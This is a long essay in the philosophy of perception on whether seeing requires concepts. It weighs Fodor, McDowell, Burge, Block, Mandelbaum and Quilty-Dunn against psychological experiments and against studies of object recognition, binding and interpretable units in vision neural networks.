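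This is a good answer to Fodor's argument as a proof, although it won't persuade someone willing to credit insects with concepts. Fodor's support for the second step is also weakest for object recognition. As the dog walks away, vision is known to hold its size, shape and colour constant. Getting from these properties to its being a dog would take a further argument.

### McDowell's argument from justification

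John McDowell's argument for requiring concepts is about justification rather than how vision works. If someone asks the woman in the kitchen why she believes there is a dog on the floor, she can answer that she sees it. According to McDowell, her experience can give her a reason for this belief only if its content can be put in terms of concepts she has. Otherwise, on this view, the experience might cause her belief, as a knock on the head might, but would not support it. Green notes that the most straightforward explanation of how experiences meet this condition is that they are made up of the perceiver's concepts.

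Burge and other nonconceptualists deny that an experience must have the same kind of content as the belief it supports. On one proposal, the content of the experience only has to imply what the person believes. Anything that is a particular shade of brown is brown, so seeing that shade can support the woman's belief that the dog is brown even if she has no concept of the shade. A follower of McDowell could answer that she must also be able to appreciate the connection. She may well need concepts for that, but they could be part of her belief and her reflection on it without being part of her experience.

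Total Conceptualism also makes it hard to explain how anyone acquires a first concept. If children could see only what they already had concepts for, they could not get their most basic concepts by looking at things. Roskies (2008) argues that we would then have to accept an extreme view on which such concepts are innate. Quilty-Dunn, himself a conceptualist, thinks the argument from justification has been defeated by evidence about children and animals, who perceive things while lacking many of the usual signs of conceptual thought. He still thinks that some of vision's products are conceptual, because thought uses concepts and vision would be more useful to thought if some of what it delivered were already conceptual.

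### Pictures shown for 13 milliseconds

People can recognise what is in a picture after seeing it very briefly. Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, showed participants six or twelve pictures in a row for 13 to 80 milliseconds each, with no gap between them. Just before or just after the series, the researchers gave a short description such as "swan", "traffic jam" or "bear catching fish". Participants said whether any picture had matched it, and if they said yes, they chose between two pictures.

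Participants did better than chance even at 13 milliseconds per picture, when all twelve pictures went by in 156 milliseconds, less time than a blink. Their accuracy improved with longer exposures and when the description came first. Accuracy was similar for six and twelve pictures, although a memory limited to about four items should have halved it for twelve. Potter and colleagues concluded that the signal passes forward through the visual system without help from feedback, much as it does in the vision networks described earlier.

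The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum concludes that vision itself must deliver the concept, because recognition is too fast here for thought to apply one after vision has finished. He means basic-level concepts, the ones in the middle of a hierarchy that people use most readily, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "hooded warbler".

Block replies that the time the brain spends processing a picture matters, not the time the picture stays on the screen. He compares this processing to a carwash, an analogy Potter took from Jeremy Wolfe. One car can be washed while the car ahead is being dried, and they interfere with each other only if they are at the same stage. Similarly, a new picture can arrive while the visual system is still working on earlier ones. When the description came last, it followed the final picture by 200 milliseconds, and people could take as long as they liked to answer, so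 they had time to apply a concept to the products of vision. Block points out that the experiment does not show whether concepts are attached to pictures during visual processing or afterwards.

Block also cites Maguire and Howe (2016), who put patterns of lines and edges between the pictures to interrupt processing. People then failed at 13 and 27 milliseconds but not at 53. Since lines and edges matter at early stages of vision, Block infers that the brain was still processing the pictures at an early stage when the next image arrived. Mandelbaum (2024), reviewing Block's book in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking, by Ned Block*, replies that the same researchers did find the effect at 13 milliseconds with two of their four kinds of interrupting image. He adds that Howe (2017) later found it at 31 milliseconds even with coloured lines. This is a fair defence of Potter's finding, but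 it doesn't answer Block's main point, because showing a picture even more briefly would not tell us when the concept came in.

Experiments that time the response avoid some of this difficulty. Kirchner and Thorpe (2006) showed people two pictures side by side, one of which contained an animal, and asked them to look towards it. The median time for a correct eye movement was 228 milliseconds, but about half the participants were already more accurate than chance at 150 milliseconds. Kirchner and Thorpe put the minimum reaction time at 120 milliseconds. If programming the eye movement takes 20 to 25 milliseconds, that leaves 95 to 100 milliseconds for vision.

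Block suggests that people may use the concept before the pictures appear. Someone told to look for animals can prepare to look towards whatever vision classifies as an animal, and the response can then depend on a nonconceptual category. It may even depend on something simpler. Bria Long, Talia Konkle and their colleagues altered photographs so that people could no longer tell what they showed, while keeping much of their texture. People who could not identify any of the objects still found an altered animal faster among altered artefacts than among other altered animals. This seems to be partly because animals have more curved contours. Long and Konkle (2017) also asked people which of two altered pictures was larger on the screen. People were slower when the larger picture came from a cup and the smaller one from a car, although they did not know what either picture showed. A fast response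 to animals is therefore not by itself evidence that someone has recognised an animal.

Mandelbaum's best example is faces. People can move their eyes to a face in about 100 milliseconds, and Crouzet and colleagues (2010) found that their eyes are drawn towards the face even when their task is to find the vehicle. Preparation can't explain this, since they had prepared to look for something else. This finding is good evidence that vision picks out faces, or something closely correlated with them, on its own. But Block already believes that vision represents faces, and denies only that it uses a concept to do so.

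Mandelbaum tries to close this gap with an argument about snakes. He thinks the visual system contains modules, which are fast, specialised processors that draw on their own limited information. A snake module would be useful because it makes people jump away from snakes. Mistaking a hose for a snake now and then is useful, but mistaking it for a snake-shaped object has no such advantage. Mandelbaum concludes that the module must output the concept of a snake. The argument gives some reason to think that the output represents snakes rather than shapes. It does not show that the output is a concept in Block's sense, because an animal could jump away from snakes in response to a representation that it never used to think about them.

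For ordinary objects such as birds and cars, Mandelbaum relies more on Grill-Spector and Kanwisher (2005). He describes their result as showing that people know what an object is at the basic level as soon as they can tell that they have seen anything, but take longer and make more errors with narrower categories. Block answers that people apply basic-level concepts faster than others almost by definition, so the difference could arise after vision has finished. Mandelbaum objects that the basic level has other distinguishing features, such as short names and early learning, and that none of these implies faster perception. He is right that the speed needs explaining, but a concept that children learn early and adults use constantly might well be quick to apply, whether people apply it during vision or afterwards.

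Block makes a similar point about a 1975 experiment by Potter and Faulconer, which Mandelbaum raised in discussion. People who had to say whether a carrot was a food were slightly faster when they saw a picture of a carrot than when they read the word. But they knew in advance that the category was food, so they could have classified the picture as food without using the concept of a carrot. The result therefore doesn't show that the picture activated that concept as directly as the word did.

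### Previews that survive a change from word to picture

Quilty-Dunn's evidence concerns what vision stores about an object as it moves. When a dog runs behind a tree and comes out the other side, the visual system has to treat it as one dog rather than two. Psychologists explain this by supposing that the visual system creates an "object file", a representation that tracks a particular object and stores information about it.

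To find out what such a file contains, researchers show participants two boxes on a screen, for example one with an apple in it and one with a loaf of bread. The pictures vanish, the boxes move, and then a picture appears in one of the boxes for the participant to name. People name an apple faster if they have just seen one in either box, which is ordinary priming. They are faster still if it appears in the box that held the apple, even if that box is now on the other side of the screen. This extra speed is called the object-specific preview benefit, and it suggests that the file for that box contained something about apples.

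Quilty-Dunn, in *Perceptual Pluralism*, describes several experiments in which the preview and the test looked nothing alike. Gordon and Irwin found the benefit when the preview was "bread" and the test was "BREAD" (1996), and when the preview was the word "apple" and the test was a picture of an apple (2000). Jordan and colleagues (2010) used pictures as previews and sounds as tests. People saw, for example, a telephone and a cat in two boxes, which then moved to opposite sides. They recognised a ringing sound as a match faster when it came from the side where the telephone's box had gone. Throughout the experiment, they silently repeated words, which was meant to keep them from storing the objects' names.

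Burge has suggested that vision could handle a kind such as bananas through a generic banana shape. This would not explain the result with the word "apple", which is not shaped like an apple. Simple association also seems insufficient, because seeing "doctor" in a box made people faster to respond to "nurse" anywhere on the screen, but no faster in that box than elsewhere. Quilty-Dunn infers that the file contains a separate symbol for the category, which is not tied to any look or sound and behaves like a concept.

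Block agrees that these files may contain concepts but denies that they belong to perception. He thinks "object file" names two different things, the representation vision uses while tracking an object and what remains of it in working memory. The boxes in these experiments move for a second or more before the test, so people have to hold the preview in memory, and Block thinks that storing it there puts it into conceptual form. He argues that working memory changes what it stores. Kwak and Curtis (2022), for instance, asked people to remember either the tilt of a striped pattern or the direction of a cloud of moving dots. Brain scans during the delay suggested that people stored much the same thing in both cases, a single tilted stripe, which kept what the task required and left out the rest.

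Quilty-Dunn's main answer comes from Mitroff and colleagues (2005), who showed people two objects that moved together and then apart, so that they could have either bounced off or passed through each other. People judged that the objects had passed through, but the preview benefit followed the paths the objects would have taken if they had bounced. If thought had reshaped the files, one would expect them to match people's judgement. Quilty-Dunn also points out that the eyes jump several times a second and that the visual system uses this same memory to match up objects from one glance to the next, so it would be odd if the memory were not part of vision.

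The bouncing experiment is strong evidence that vision assigns files to objects without relying on judgement, but it doesn't show how the symbol for apples got into the file. In the experiment with words, people had to read "apple" before information about apples could enter the file, and everyone agrees that reading a word for its meaning uses concepts. Vision might keep track of the file while other parts of the mind add information to it. Some of Quilty-Dunn's other evidence is harder to explain this way. Gordon and Vollmer (2010) found that changing an object's colour during an eye movement reduced the benefit for things with a typical colour, such as bananas, but not for things like buckets. The object's category seems to affect which features vision uses to follow it. Block could say that vision has learned which shapes go with which colours, but that would at least commit him to more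 than he needs to say about colour alone.

Quilty-Dunn also uses object files to argue against Burge's claim that attributives in perception always help to pick something out. Gordon and colleagues (2008) found that turning an object round disrupted tracking when the object was near the centre of gaze but not when it was further out, although people could still report how the outlying object had turned. Quilty-Dunn concludes that an object file can represent an object as facing left without using this to identify it, which is the structure of "that is F" rather than "that F". Burge could respond that a property might help to single out an object at one moment without helping to follow it to the next. Researchers are still studying this question. In *Probing the language of perception*, Caulfield, Halberda and Green (2026) investigated whether object files separate the features that individuate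 an object from those that don't. According to the paper's full title, files distinguish features that pop out from "ancillary" ones.

### In defence of the stored-symbol view

Even if vision does put a symbol for dogs in its files, an animal with that symbol might be unable to reason about dogs. Quilty-Dunn's stored-symbol view is meant to show that the symbol would still be a concept. We explain someone's ability to reason about dogs by saying that she has certain symbols and that her mind operates on them. He argues that this explanation would be circular if having the symbols just meant being able to reason.

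Quilty-Dunn then considers what can stop someone from using a concept. He imagines a thinker with a very small working memory who has the concept of a horse smaller than the largest Clydesdale on Earth. Whenever she tries to use it in a longer thought, she runs out of memory before she can complete the thought. It seems wrong to say she lacks the concept, since the problem is her memory. A whole species might have the same limitation by nature. Suppose its members use a symbol to identify things they see but can't keep the symbol active once those things are gone. If a memory chip would let them start reasoning with the symbol immediately, it is tempting to say they had the concept all along.

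Fodor thought that having the concept of a dog required at least being able to think about dogs. Quilty-Dunn drops this requirement. People often fail to retrieve something they know, and evolution could in principle leave a species with symbols that none of its members could ever retrieve. On his view, these symbols would still be concepts if they had the right format. A concept has to be the kind of symbol that can serve as a predicate in a structure fit for logical inference, if the rest of the mind allows it.

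This leads Quilty-Dunn to look for concepts in guppies and jumping spiders. Guppies can tell a shoal of three from a shoal of four but not six from eight, which suggests that they keep track of small numbers of individuals as humans do. Jumping spiders hesitate if the number of prey changes from one to two or from two to three during their approach, but not if it changes from three to six. Quilty-Dunn takes these limits as signs that these animals have the same object files as humans, and so use the same format. He admits that the inference is not conclusive. It also gives little support to claims about recognition, because a spider could keep count of two things without a symbol for what kind of thing they are.

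Block replies that only a symbol's function could make it mean dogs. This reply is strongest against symbols that nobody could ever retrieve, and weaker against the example of the thinker with the small memory. Quilty-Dunn mentions a compromise in which having a concept requires a state that could be used in reasoning given the right surroundings. He says that even a follower of Fodor could accept this, and it is not far from Block's own definition. The two sides would still disagree about whether a representation's function or its structure makes it a concept.

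### Learning to see pine trees

People have to learn categories such as dogs and pine trees, so it matters whether learning can change what vision represents. Susanna Siegel argues that it can, starting from how things look. Her opening example in *Rich or Thin?* (Siegel and Byrne 2015) is a stranger in a lift whose discomfort at your arrival is obvious. Her pine-tree case uses what she calls the method of phenomenal contrast. She compares the experiences that the same trees produce before and after the learning, and asks what best explains the difference. Block notes that she extends the argument to individuals, so that one might see a man as John Malkovich.

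Another of Block's explanations of the pine-tree case is that the learner has become familiar with certain contours. Mary Peterson and her colleagues showed people pictures with a black region and a white region, either of which could be seen as an object against the other. People were more likely to see the white region as the object when its edge outlined a standing woman than when the same picture was upside down. In related experiments, people were more likely to see familiar shapes as objects whether or not they knew what the shapes were. So experience with a shape can change how a scene looks without relying on a concept of the thing with that shape, and the same could be true of pine trees.

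Block develops the point using what he calls recognitional coextension. People can recognise scenes too quickly for general knowledge to help much, so some cluster of low-level features must be present wherever they can recognise a pine. An experience of that cluster and an experience of pines as pines would then occur together in every case the learner could recognise. Siegel's method allows for experimental evidence in principle, but Block objects that when she applies it she compares experiences only by reflecting on them, which can't show which of the two experiences the learner has.

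Even if Siegel is right, her conclusion is about which properties vision represents. A conceptualist needs to add that vision represents the learned ones by means of concepts. Berger and Rosenthal, in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, hold that people perceive colours and shapes through mental qualities alone, but perceive something as a dog through mental qualities together with conceptual content. This view has some appeal for pine trees, since people usually learn to recognise them while learning what they are. But learning the two together does not make them one ability, and Block can treat identifying the tree as a pine as a judgement that quickly follows recognising it.

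### What is verbal and what is not

Some of this disagreement is about words. As Green reports, Mandelbaum has defined conceptualists as people who think vision itself categorises things, and nonconceptualists as people who think categorising comes later. By that definition Block is a conceptualist. Similarly, Quilty-Dunn and Block could agree on everything the unused symbol in the park-gate camera does and still disagree about whether to call it a concept. Mandelbaum says he and Block agree far more than they disagree. Both believe in a real border between perception and thought, and he says their differences are about proportions.

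The disagreement with Fodor is not just verbal. According to Block, he, Burge and Fodor all agree that a concept must be suited to a role in propositional structures, but they disagree about whether anything of that sort occurs in vision. In the kitchen example, the question is whether the woman's visual system represents the dog with the same type of item she uses to think that dogs should not eat chocolate. If so, she can use that item directly in thought; otherwise, something has to convert one type into the other.

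Block's answer depends on his view that perception is iconic, which makes it hard for him to explain how vision represents categories. In *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, Gross points out that Block's account of iconic representation requires what is represented to come in degrees. Temperature does, but being a face does not seem to, because one thing is not more of a face than another. Block could say that vision represents degrees of something like being a face and that thought turns these into a yes-or-no judgement. He could also drop the requirement of degrees and say only that relations among the representations mirror relations among the categories. Gross doubts that this would cover a representation that belongs to no such family, such as seeing something simply as an object. Without a good answer, Block would have to allow that vision contains something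 more like a symbol than a picture. Burge's distinction between perceptual attributives and concepts would still let him deny that this symbol is the one people think with.

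## Whether a vision network perceives, conceives or does neither

Nobody can look inside an infant or a wasp and check that no concept is at work when it sees something. Researchers can inspect every number in a vision network, so a network looks like a cleaner test case. A nonconceptualist could argue as follows:

1. A vision network recognises objects.
2. A vision network has no concepts.
3. Therefore, recognising objects does not require concepts.

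This is an existence argument, since one real example is enough. Block's case of the solitary wasp has much the same form. The conclusion follows from the premises only if "recognise" and "concept" each keep the same meaning throughout, and both words have some senses that are easier to satisfy than others.

### Testing the premises

Test scores support the first premise. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million photographs, sorted 50,000 new ones into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the right category for 16.4% of the photographs, compared with 25.8% for the best algorithm of the year before, according to Wichmann and Geirhos's *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023). By 2023 the best networks failed less than 1% of the time. The networks succeed at what vision scientists call core object recognition, the fast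 sorting of things into everyday categories such as cat or car. People can do more, such as pick out their own cat from a dozen in the garden.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a network is responding to the objects. Malhotra and colleagues (2020) inserted single pixels into photographs to match particular categories. Networks learned to sort the photographs by these pixels, even when a person could hardly see the pixels. Such a network might give the right answer for a photograph of a dog without responding to the dog. The first premise therefore needs evidence about what the network responds to, as well as how often it is right.

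The second premise is plausible for a network that only classifies. Nothing in the network evaluates the score for "dog" against a goal or draws a conclusion from it, so by Block's definition the network has no concept of a dog, even though engineers call its output a decision. It probably has none on Quilty-Dunn's stored-symbol view either, since one number in a list of a thousand scores is not obviously the right kind of symbol. Someone who uses "concept" to mean a category with labelled examples would reject the premise immediately.

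A conceptualist could accept the second premise and use it against the first. If recognising something as a dog means applying the concept of a dog, then a system without concepts sorts dogs but does not recognise them. This reply is consistent, but it makes conceptualism true by definition, so no discovery about networks or animals could count against it. If recognition means only a common response to things that look different, the argument is much stronger, but it shows only that some system can sort photographs into everyday categories without concepts, which many conceptualists could accept.

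Even a sound argument of this kind would not establish how the woman in the kitchen sees the dog. Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish between using a network as a proof of principle and using it as a model of human vision. As a proof of principle, a network can show that images contain enough information for a given task. This weakens one motive for conceptualism, the thought that an image contains too little information to reveal a dog without the viewer's knowledge. It does not weaken the case made by Mandelbaum and Quilty-Dunn, who argue from experiments that human vision uses concepts. To apply the result to people, we would need evidence that networks and people recognise objects in similar ways.

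### Abstraction and the beginnings of concepts

Some philosophers think the second premise underestimates networks. The classical empiricists held that we form general ideas by noticing what things have in common and leaving out their differences, but they never explained how the mind leaves out those differences. Cameron Buckner thinks convolutional networks supply the missing mechanism.

Buckner's *Deep Learning* describes max-pooling, a step that many of these networks apply after their filters. A max-pooling unit receives the outputs of several filters and passes on only the largest. Suppose a filter for vertical lines gives 0.2 at some spot and a filter for horizontal lines gives 0.9. The next layer receives only the 0.9, which indicates a line at that spot but not its direction. Later layers do the same pooling for angles and more complex shapes. After many such steps, the network can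 respond in the same way to dogs in different places and poses. Buckner concludes that these networks already model one important component of general intelligence, a particular kind of abstraction.

Block asked of Berkeley's triangle how a thinker knows when to ignore a detail. The question does not arise for a max-pooling unit, because it always discards the detail. But someone with the concept of a triangle can also bring the detail back, for instance to prove something about triangles with two equal sides, and it cannot be recovered from the pooled number alone. So pooling may explain how a general response arises, but a concept also requires an ability to use that response. Vision transformers also recognise objects without built-in pooling of this kind, so pooling cannot be the only mechanism.

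Researchers found that networks trained only to name scenes, such as bedrooms and parks, contained units that responded to beds or trees. From this, Ezequiel López-Rubio infers in *Throwing light on black boxes* that such categories are present in collections of images and are not merely human inventions, although the words for them are. Since these networks process no language, he also infers that visual categories do not depend on grammar.

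The inference about grammar is reasonable for these categories, but the claim that people gave the networks no hints is less well supported. People chose the scene labels, and bedrooms contain beds, so training a network to tell bedrooms from kitchens rewards it for detecting beds. Human interests therefore influenced which objects were useful to detect, even though nobody had to supply the word "bed".

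López-Rubio says he is using Buckner's "deflated" notion of a concept, and he doesn't claim that the networks have full concepts. He defines a unit's category as the set of images that push its activity above some threshold. If the images that activate a unit most strongly are ones a person would call doors, the unit's category is "door". By this definition, the unit has its category whatever the rest of the network does with its output, much as the park-gate camera writes a symbol that it never reads. The person looking at the images also has to connect them with a concept. Such a category could be a starting point for concepts in Block's sense, but it could equally be a perceptual attributive or something simpler than either.

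### Likeness without identity

Jesse Lopes accepts Buckner's account of how convolutional networks work but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?* (2023), Lopes revives two arguments that the philosopher Edmund Husserl made against the empiricists.

A red triangle is like a red square in colour and like a green triangle in shape. To form a general representation of red, a system has to group things by colour. If it can rely only on likeness, it can identify colour as the relevant respect only by its likeness to earlier cases, which it grouped by their likeness to still earlier ones. Lopes argues that this regress never reaches the single, definite content that a concept needs.

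The other argument is that likeness presupposes identity. Two things are alike in some respect, such as colour, and that respect must be the same for both. An account that builds concepts out of likeness therefore assumes the sameness it was supposed to explain. Lopes thinks this applies to AlexNet, whose designers counted two images as similar if the 4,096 numbers each produced in the last hidden layer were close. In his view, such a network can represent things as dog-like, but never as dogs. He concludes that networks have no concepts and, strictly speaking, do not recognise objects. If he is right, the second premise of the existence argument is true and the first is false.

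The regress is less of a problem for a trained network than it seems. After training, the weights are fixed, so a feature's strength $v \cdot z$ uses the same $v$ for every image. The network doesn't have to identify how two images are alike before responding to the likeness. Lopes could reply that using the same direction each time doesn't give the feature a definite content, since nothing in $v$ settles whether it stands for red or for red and shiny. That is a fair objection, but it applies to brain cells too. Block would answer it by looking at the representation's function, and Lopes's argument doesn't rule that out.

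Lopes also holds that representing objects requires logical equipment such as negation, identity and quantifiers ("all" and "some"). Burge denies this, because on his account animals can perceive bodies without any propositional thought. A follower of Burge could agree with Lopes that the network has no concepts and still think it might perceive.

Lopes considers the objection that his conditions on content must be too strict, given how well networks recognise things. He grants that this success justifies ignoring the conditions to some degree, but only temporarily, because a full theory has to explain how concepts enter into logical relations. He proposes combining two systems, so that learning from likeness brings the mind close to a category, and this triggers a separate symbol in a language of thought. The concept would then come after the sorting, which leaves room for something like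 Block's view.

### Findings that networks fail to reproduce

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that networks account for almost none of the results of psychological research. If so, we can't infer how a person recognises a dog from how a network does.

People are highly sensitive to how an object's parts are arranged. Hummel and Stankiewicz (1996) taught participants a set of objects and then showed them altered versions. Some versions looked very similar to the originals but changed a relation between two parts, such as moving one from above its neighbour to below it. Others changed more of the image but kept all such relations. Participants often mistook the versions with the same relations for the originals, but rarely those with a changed relation. Malhotra and colleagues (2021) trained networks on objects of this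 sort, and the networks classed both kinds of altered version as the originals, even after training on the relations.

Bowers and colleagues report that standard networks also fail to show an effect called uncrowding. If two short vertical lines are slightly out of line, people can usually say which way the upper one is shifted. A square around the lines makes this much harder, but adding more squares in a row makes it easier again, presumably because the visual system groups the squares together and handles the lines separately. Bowers and colleagues also mention things that networks can do and people cannot. Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained networks to sort about a million images of random pixels into 1,000 arbitrary categories, which suggests that networks may also name ordinary photographs partly by memorising details that people would never retain.

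Defenders of networks as models of human vision often cite similarities between networks and the brain. They show the same images to a network and to a monkey, measure how differently each responds to the two images in every pair, and check whether the two sets of differences match. Dujmović and colleagues (2022) showed that this comparison can mislead, because systems can match well while classifying images in very different ways. They trained a network on photographs containing small patches of pixels that revealed the category. With the patches in certain positions, the network's responses matched recordings from a monkey's visual cortex as closely as the responses of a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs did.

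Most of this evidence concerns networks from 2022 or earlier. Wichmann et al. (2023) reply in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* that current networks do fail many psychological tests, but that their limitations often prove temporary. For example, networks used to rely mainly on texture, and some now favour shape as people do. Bowers and colleagues answer that their commentators generally agree about the failures and the need for psychological research in building better models. According to Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), Bowers and colleagues now argue that many celebrated similarities between networks and people were never tested in a way that could have shown them to be false.

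These findings are a good reason not to treat networks as evidence about human vision. They are weaker evidence about whether networks perceive at all, since the mantis shrimp sees colours very differently from us but still sees them. Results in which a network responds to a stray pixel or a memorised pattern bear most directly on perception, because the object plays no part in the response.

### Constancy in networks

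On Burge's account, a system needs constancies and states that pick out particular things, as "that" does in "that F", in order to perceive. It does not have to resemble a human being. A system that met both conditions could have perceptual attributives without concepts, which is what a nonconceptualist would hope to find in a network.

If the network fails these conditions, it only registers information, as an amoeba does. Calling some of its answers wrong does not show that it perceives, because researchers set that standard when they label the images. If they had labelled every wolf "dog", the network would be right to call a wolf a dog. Burge requires accuracy conditions that help to explain how the system itself works.

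The results on constancy are mixed. Buckner lists size, pose, location and rotation as kinds of "nuisance" variation that convolutional networks are well designed to handle. In a footnote he adds that they have no advantage over other networks when the lighting changes or something hides part of the object. But Biscione and Bowers (2021) reported that convolutional networks do not automatically treat an object the same way when its position changes, although they can learn to.

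Networks have more trouble with new viewpoints. People can recognise faces stretched to four times their normal proportions, and objects that are partly hidden or in poses they have never seen. Bowers and colleagues report that convolutional networks do much worse under such conditions. Alcorn and colleagues (2019) found that familiar objects in strange poses easily fool them. By 2021 the largest networks, such as CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, did better on degraded images but still made different errors from people. We can infer little from this progress about whether a network can treat a surface as the same colour in sun and shade, because the images were degraded by noise and distortion rather than changes in lighting.

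A steady response would not be enough for constancy in Burge's sense. A network might score "dog" at 0.94 both before and after a brown dog walks into a shadow without representing the colour of its coat. A network that discards information about size will respond alike to near and distant dogs, but that doesn't mean it represents them as equally large. A better test would be to look for a feature that tracks the dog's real size or colour as the image changes, and then check that the network uses it.

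Some evidence suggests that networks can develop such features. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a network that learned to represent how glossy a surface looks, with no labels or built-in knowledge of how light behaves. Gloss is hard to extract from an image because shape and lighting also affect it. But Malhotra and colleagues (2021) argue that human vision is organised around finding out what is in the world, whereas training on labels rewards any pattern in the image that predicts the right label. If they are right, a network trained to classify may learn to ignore changes in viewpoint and lighting without ever representing the stable properties behind them.

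### Which patches belong to one object

A network's score for "dog" doesn't identify a particular dog. If the network averages its maps over the whole picture, one large dog and three small ones might produce much the same score. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, put the problem in terms of "things" and "stuff". Human vision picks out individual things and tracks them in object files. Peters and Kriegeskorte argued that ordinary feedforward networks, in which information runs only from input to output, represent things as if they were stuff, like a texture spread over part of the image.

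Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether this holds for vision transformers. Object binding is the grouping of features that belong to the same object. Li and colleagues divided each image into 1,369 patches and trained a probe to tell from the vectors of two patches, $x$ and $y$, whether the patches came from one object:

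$$p(\text{same}) = \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ reduce each vector to a shorter one, the probe multiplies and sums the results, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A simpler probe scored each patch separately and added the scores, so it could not detect whether the two patches matched, and it did worse.

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large, a transformer trained on images without labels. It reached 84.2% on a transformer trained on labels and 82.9% on CLIP, but only 76.3% on MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images. Since all four models are transformers, the grouping depends on how they were trained, not just on their design.

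The probe was more accurate than one that first assigned each patch to a category and then compared the categories, so it was not simply detecting that both patches looked like, say, part of a car. Li and colleagues also made a picture containing two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of the network, the probe increasingly separated one car from another. In later layers, it began to treat all the red cars as one object.

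To see whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues shuffled it among the patches of an image and retrained the component that outlines objects. The average overlap between its outlines and the real objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Supplying the correct grouping raised the overlap to 37.0%. This is better evidence than the probe alone, but it depends on the probe cleanly separating grouping information from everything else in a patch's vector. If it doesn't, the shuffling may have damaged other information too. Li and colleagues say they have not shown that binding causes better performance.

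A later study suggests that the grouping is patchier than 90% accuracy implies. Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probability of linking two patches of one object changes with the distance $d$ between them, and found a good fit to

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

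The first term shrinks with distance and the second, $c$, stays constant. In DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than fifteen patches apart. The probe correctly linked 97.5% of pairs on objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects covering 64 or more. So if a dog fills the photograph, the probe will connect its nose to its muzzle much more reliably than to its tail.

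The probe is also worse at separating two objects of the same category, such as two dogs side by side, than two objects of different categories. Singal found a gap of 12 to 13 percentage points. Directly comparing the patches' vectors gave a gap of only about 5 or 6 points, so general similarity explains less than half of the effect. Singal acknowledges that some fading with distance is to be expected, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. The amount of fading also varied considerably with the type of probe. The confusion between members of a category is more damaging than the fading to the idea that the network picks out particular things, since "that dog" is supposed to apply to only one of the two dogs.

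Peters and Kriegeskorte's description of networks as representing only stuff is therefore too simple for these transformers, which carry some information about individual objects. But grouping patches is only part of what "that" does. An object file can keep track of a ball as it passes behind a box and comes out the other side, while a network that processes each photograph separately carries no information from one to the next. In Burge's "that F", the attributive also helps single out the particular thing. In the red-car picture, the network separated the cars best in its middle layers and became much worse at telling them apart as it began to group them by category. It may have something like "that" at one stage and something like "F" at another, but Li and colleagues' results do not show that it combines them.

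## Object categories found inside vision networks

If a network has anything like the "F" in "that F", some part of its activations should respond to a category such as dogs, doors or wheels across many different photographs. Researchers have found many such features, some in single units and some in directions that combine units. Most of their papers call these features concepts, but they usually show that a feature matches a dataset concept, which is a category that somebody defined with labelled examples. The methods differ in what counts as a match.

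### Comparing units with labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the responses of single units with photographs in which most objects were labelled pixel by pixel. Their dataset, Broden, merges five older datasets and covers 584 kinds of object and 234 kinds of part, as well as scenes, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

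By a unit, Bau and colleagues mean one filter in a convolutional network together with its map. For each unit $k$ they found the level of activity that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. They enlarged the map to the size of the photograph $x$ and kept the area above that level, $M_k(x)$. They then compared this area with $L_c(x)$, the area labelled as category $c$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

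The numerator is the number of pixels in both areas, and the denominator is the number in at least one. A unit that marked exactly the pixels showing dogs would score 1 for "dog". Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a category if it scored more than 0.04.

This threshold is low. If the two areas are equally large overall, a unit passes when only 8% of each area overlaps with the other. But the 0.5% limit also makes high scores impossible for common categories. If dogs filled 5% of all the pixels, a unit that responded only to dogs could score no more than about 0.1. So a unit that barely passes may respond almost only to the category or mostly to other things, depending on how common the category is. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them.

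"Network Dissection" also reports how often people agreed that the automatic labels described the patches that activated a unit most. For the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden, the image dataset that supplies the automatic labels, has few names for the simple patterns that early layers respond to.

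Earlier work had suggested that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as single units. To test this, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of that last layer with 256 random mixtures of them. They used a rotation that later layers could undo, so the network could classify exactly as well as before, but the number of categories with a matching unit fell by 80%. This is good evidence that training tends to produce single units that match some categories. It also shows that a network without a dog unit can carry the same information about dogs as a network that has one.

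Which category a unit matches depends on which labels are on the list. People said one unit responded to windows, but the automatic method labelled it "chequered". Another unit, which people said responded to horizontal lines, was labelled "crosswalk". A third responded to both horses and dogs. Bau and colleagues gave each unit only its best label, so this one could be reported as a dog unit or a horse unit, and it might have been labelled "four-legged animal" if that had been on the list. They acknowledge that a unit scores poorly if it responds to something Broden doesn't label.

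### Learning a direction from examples

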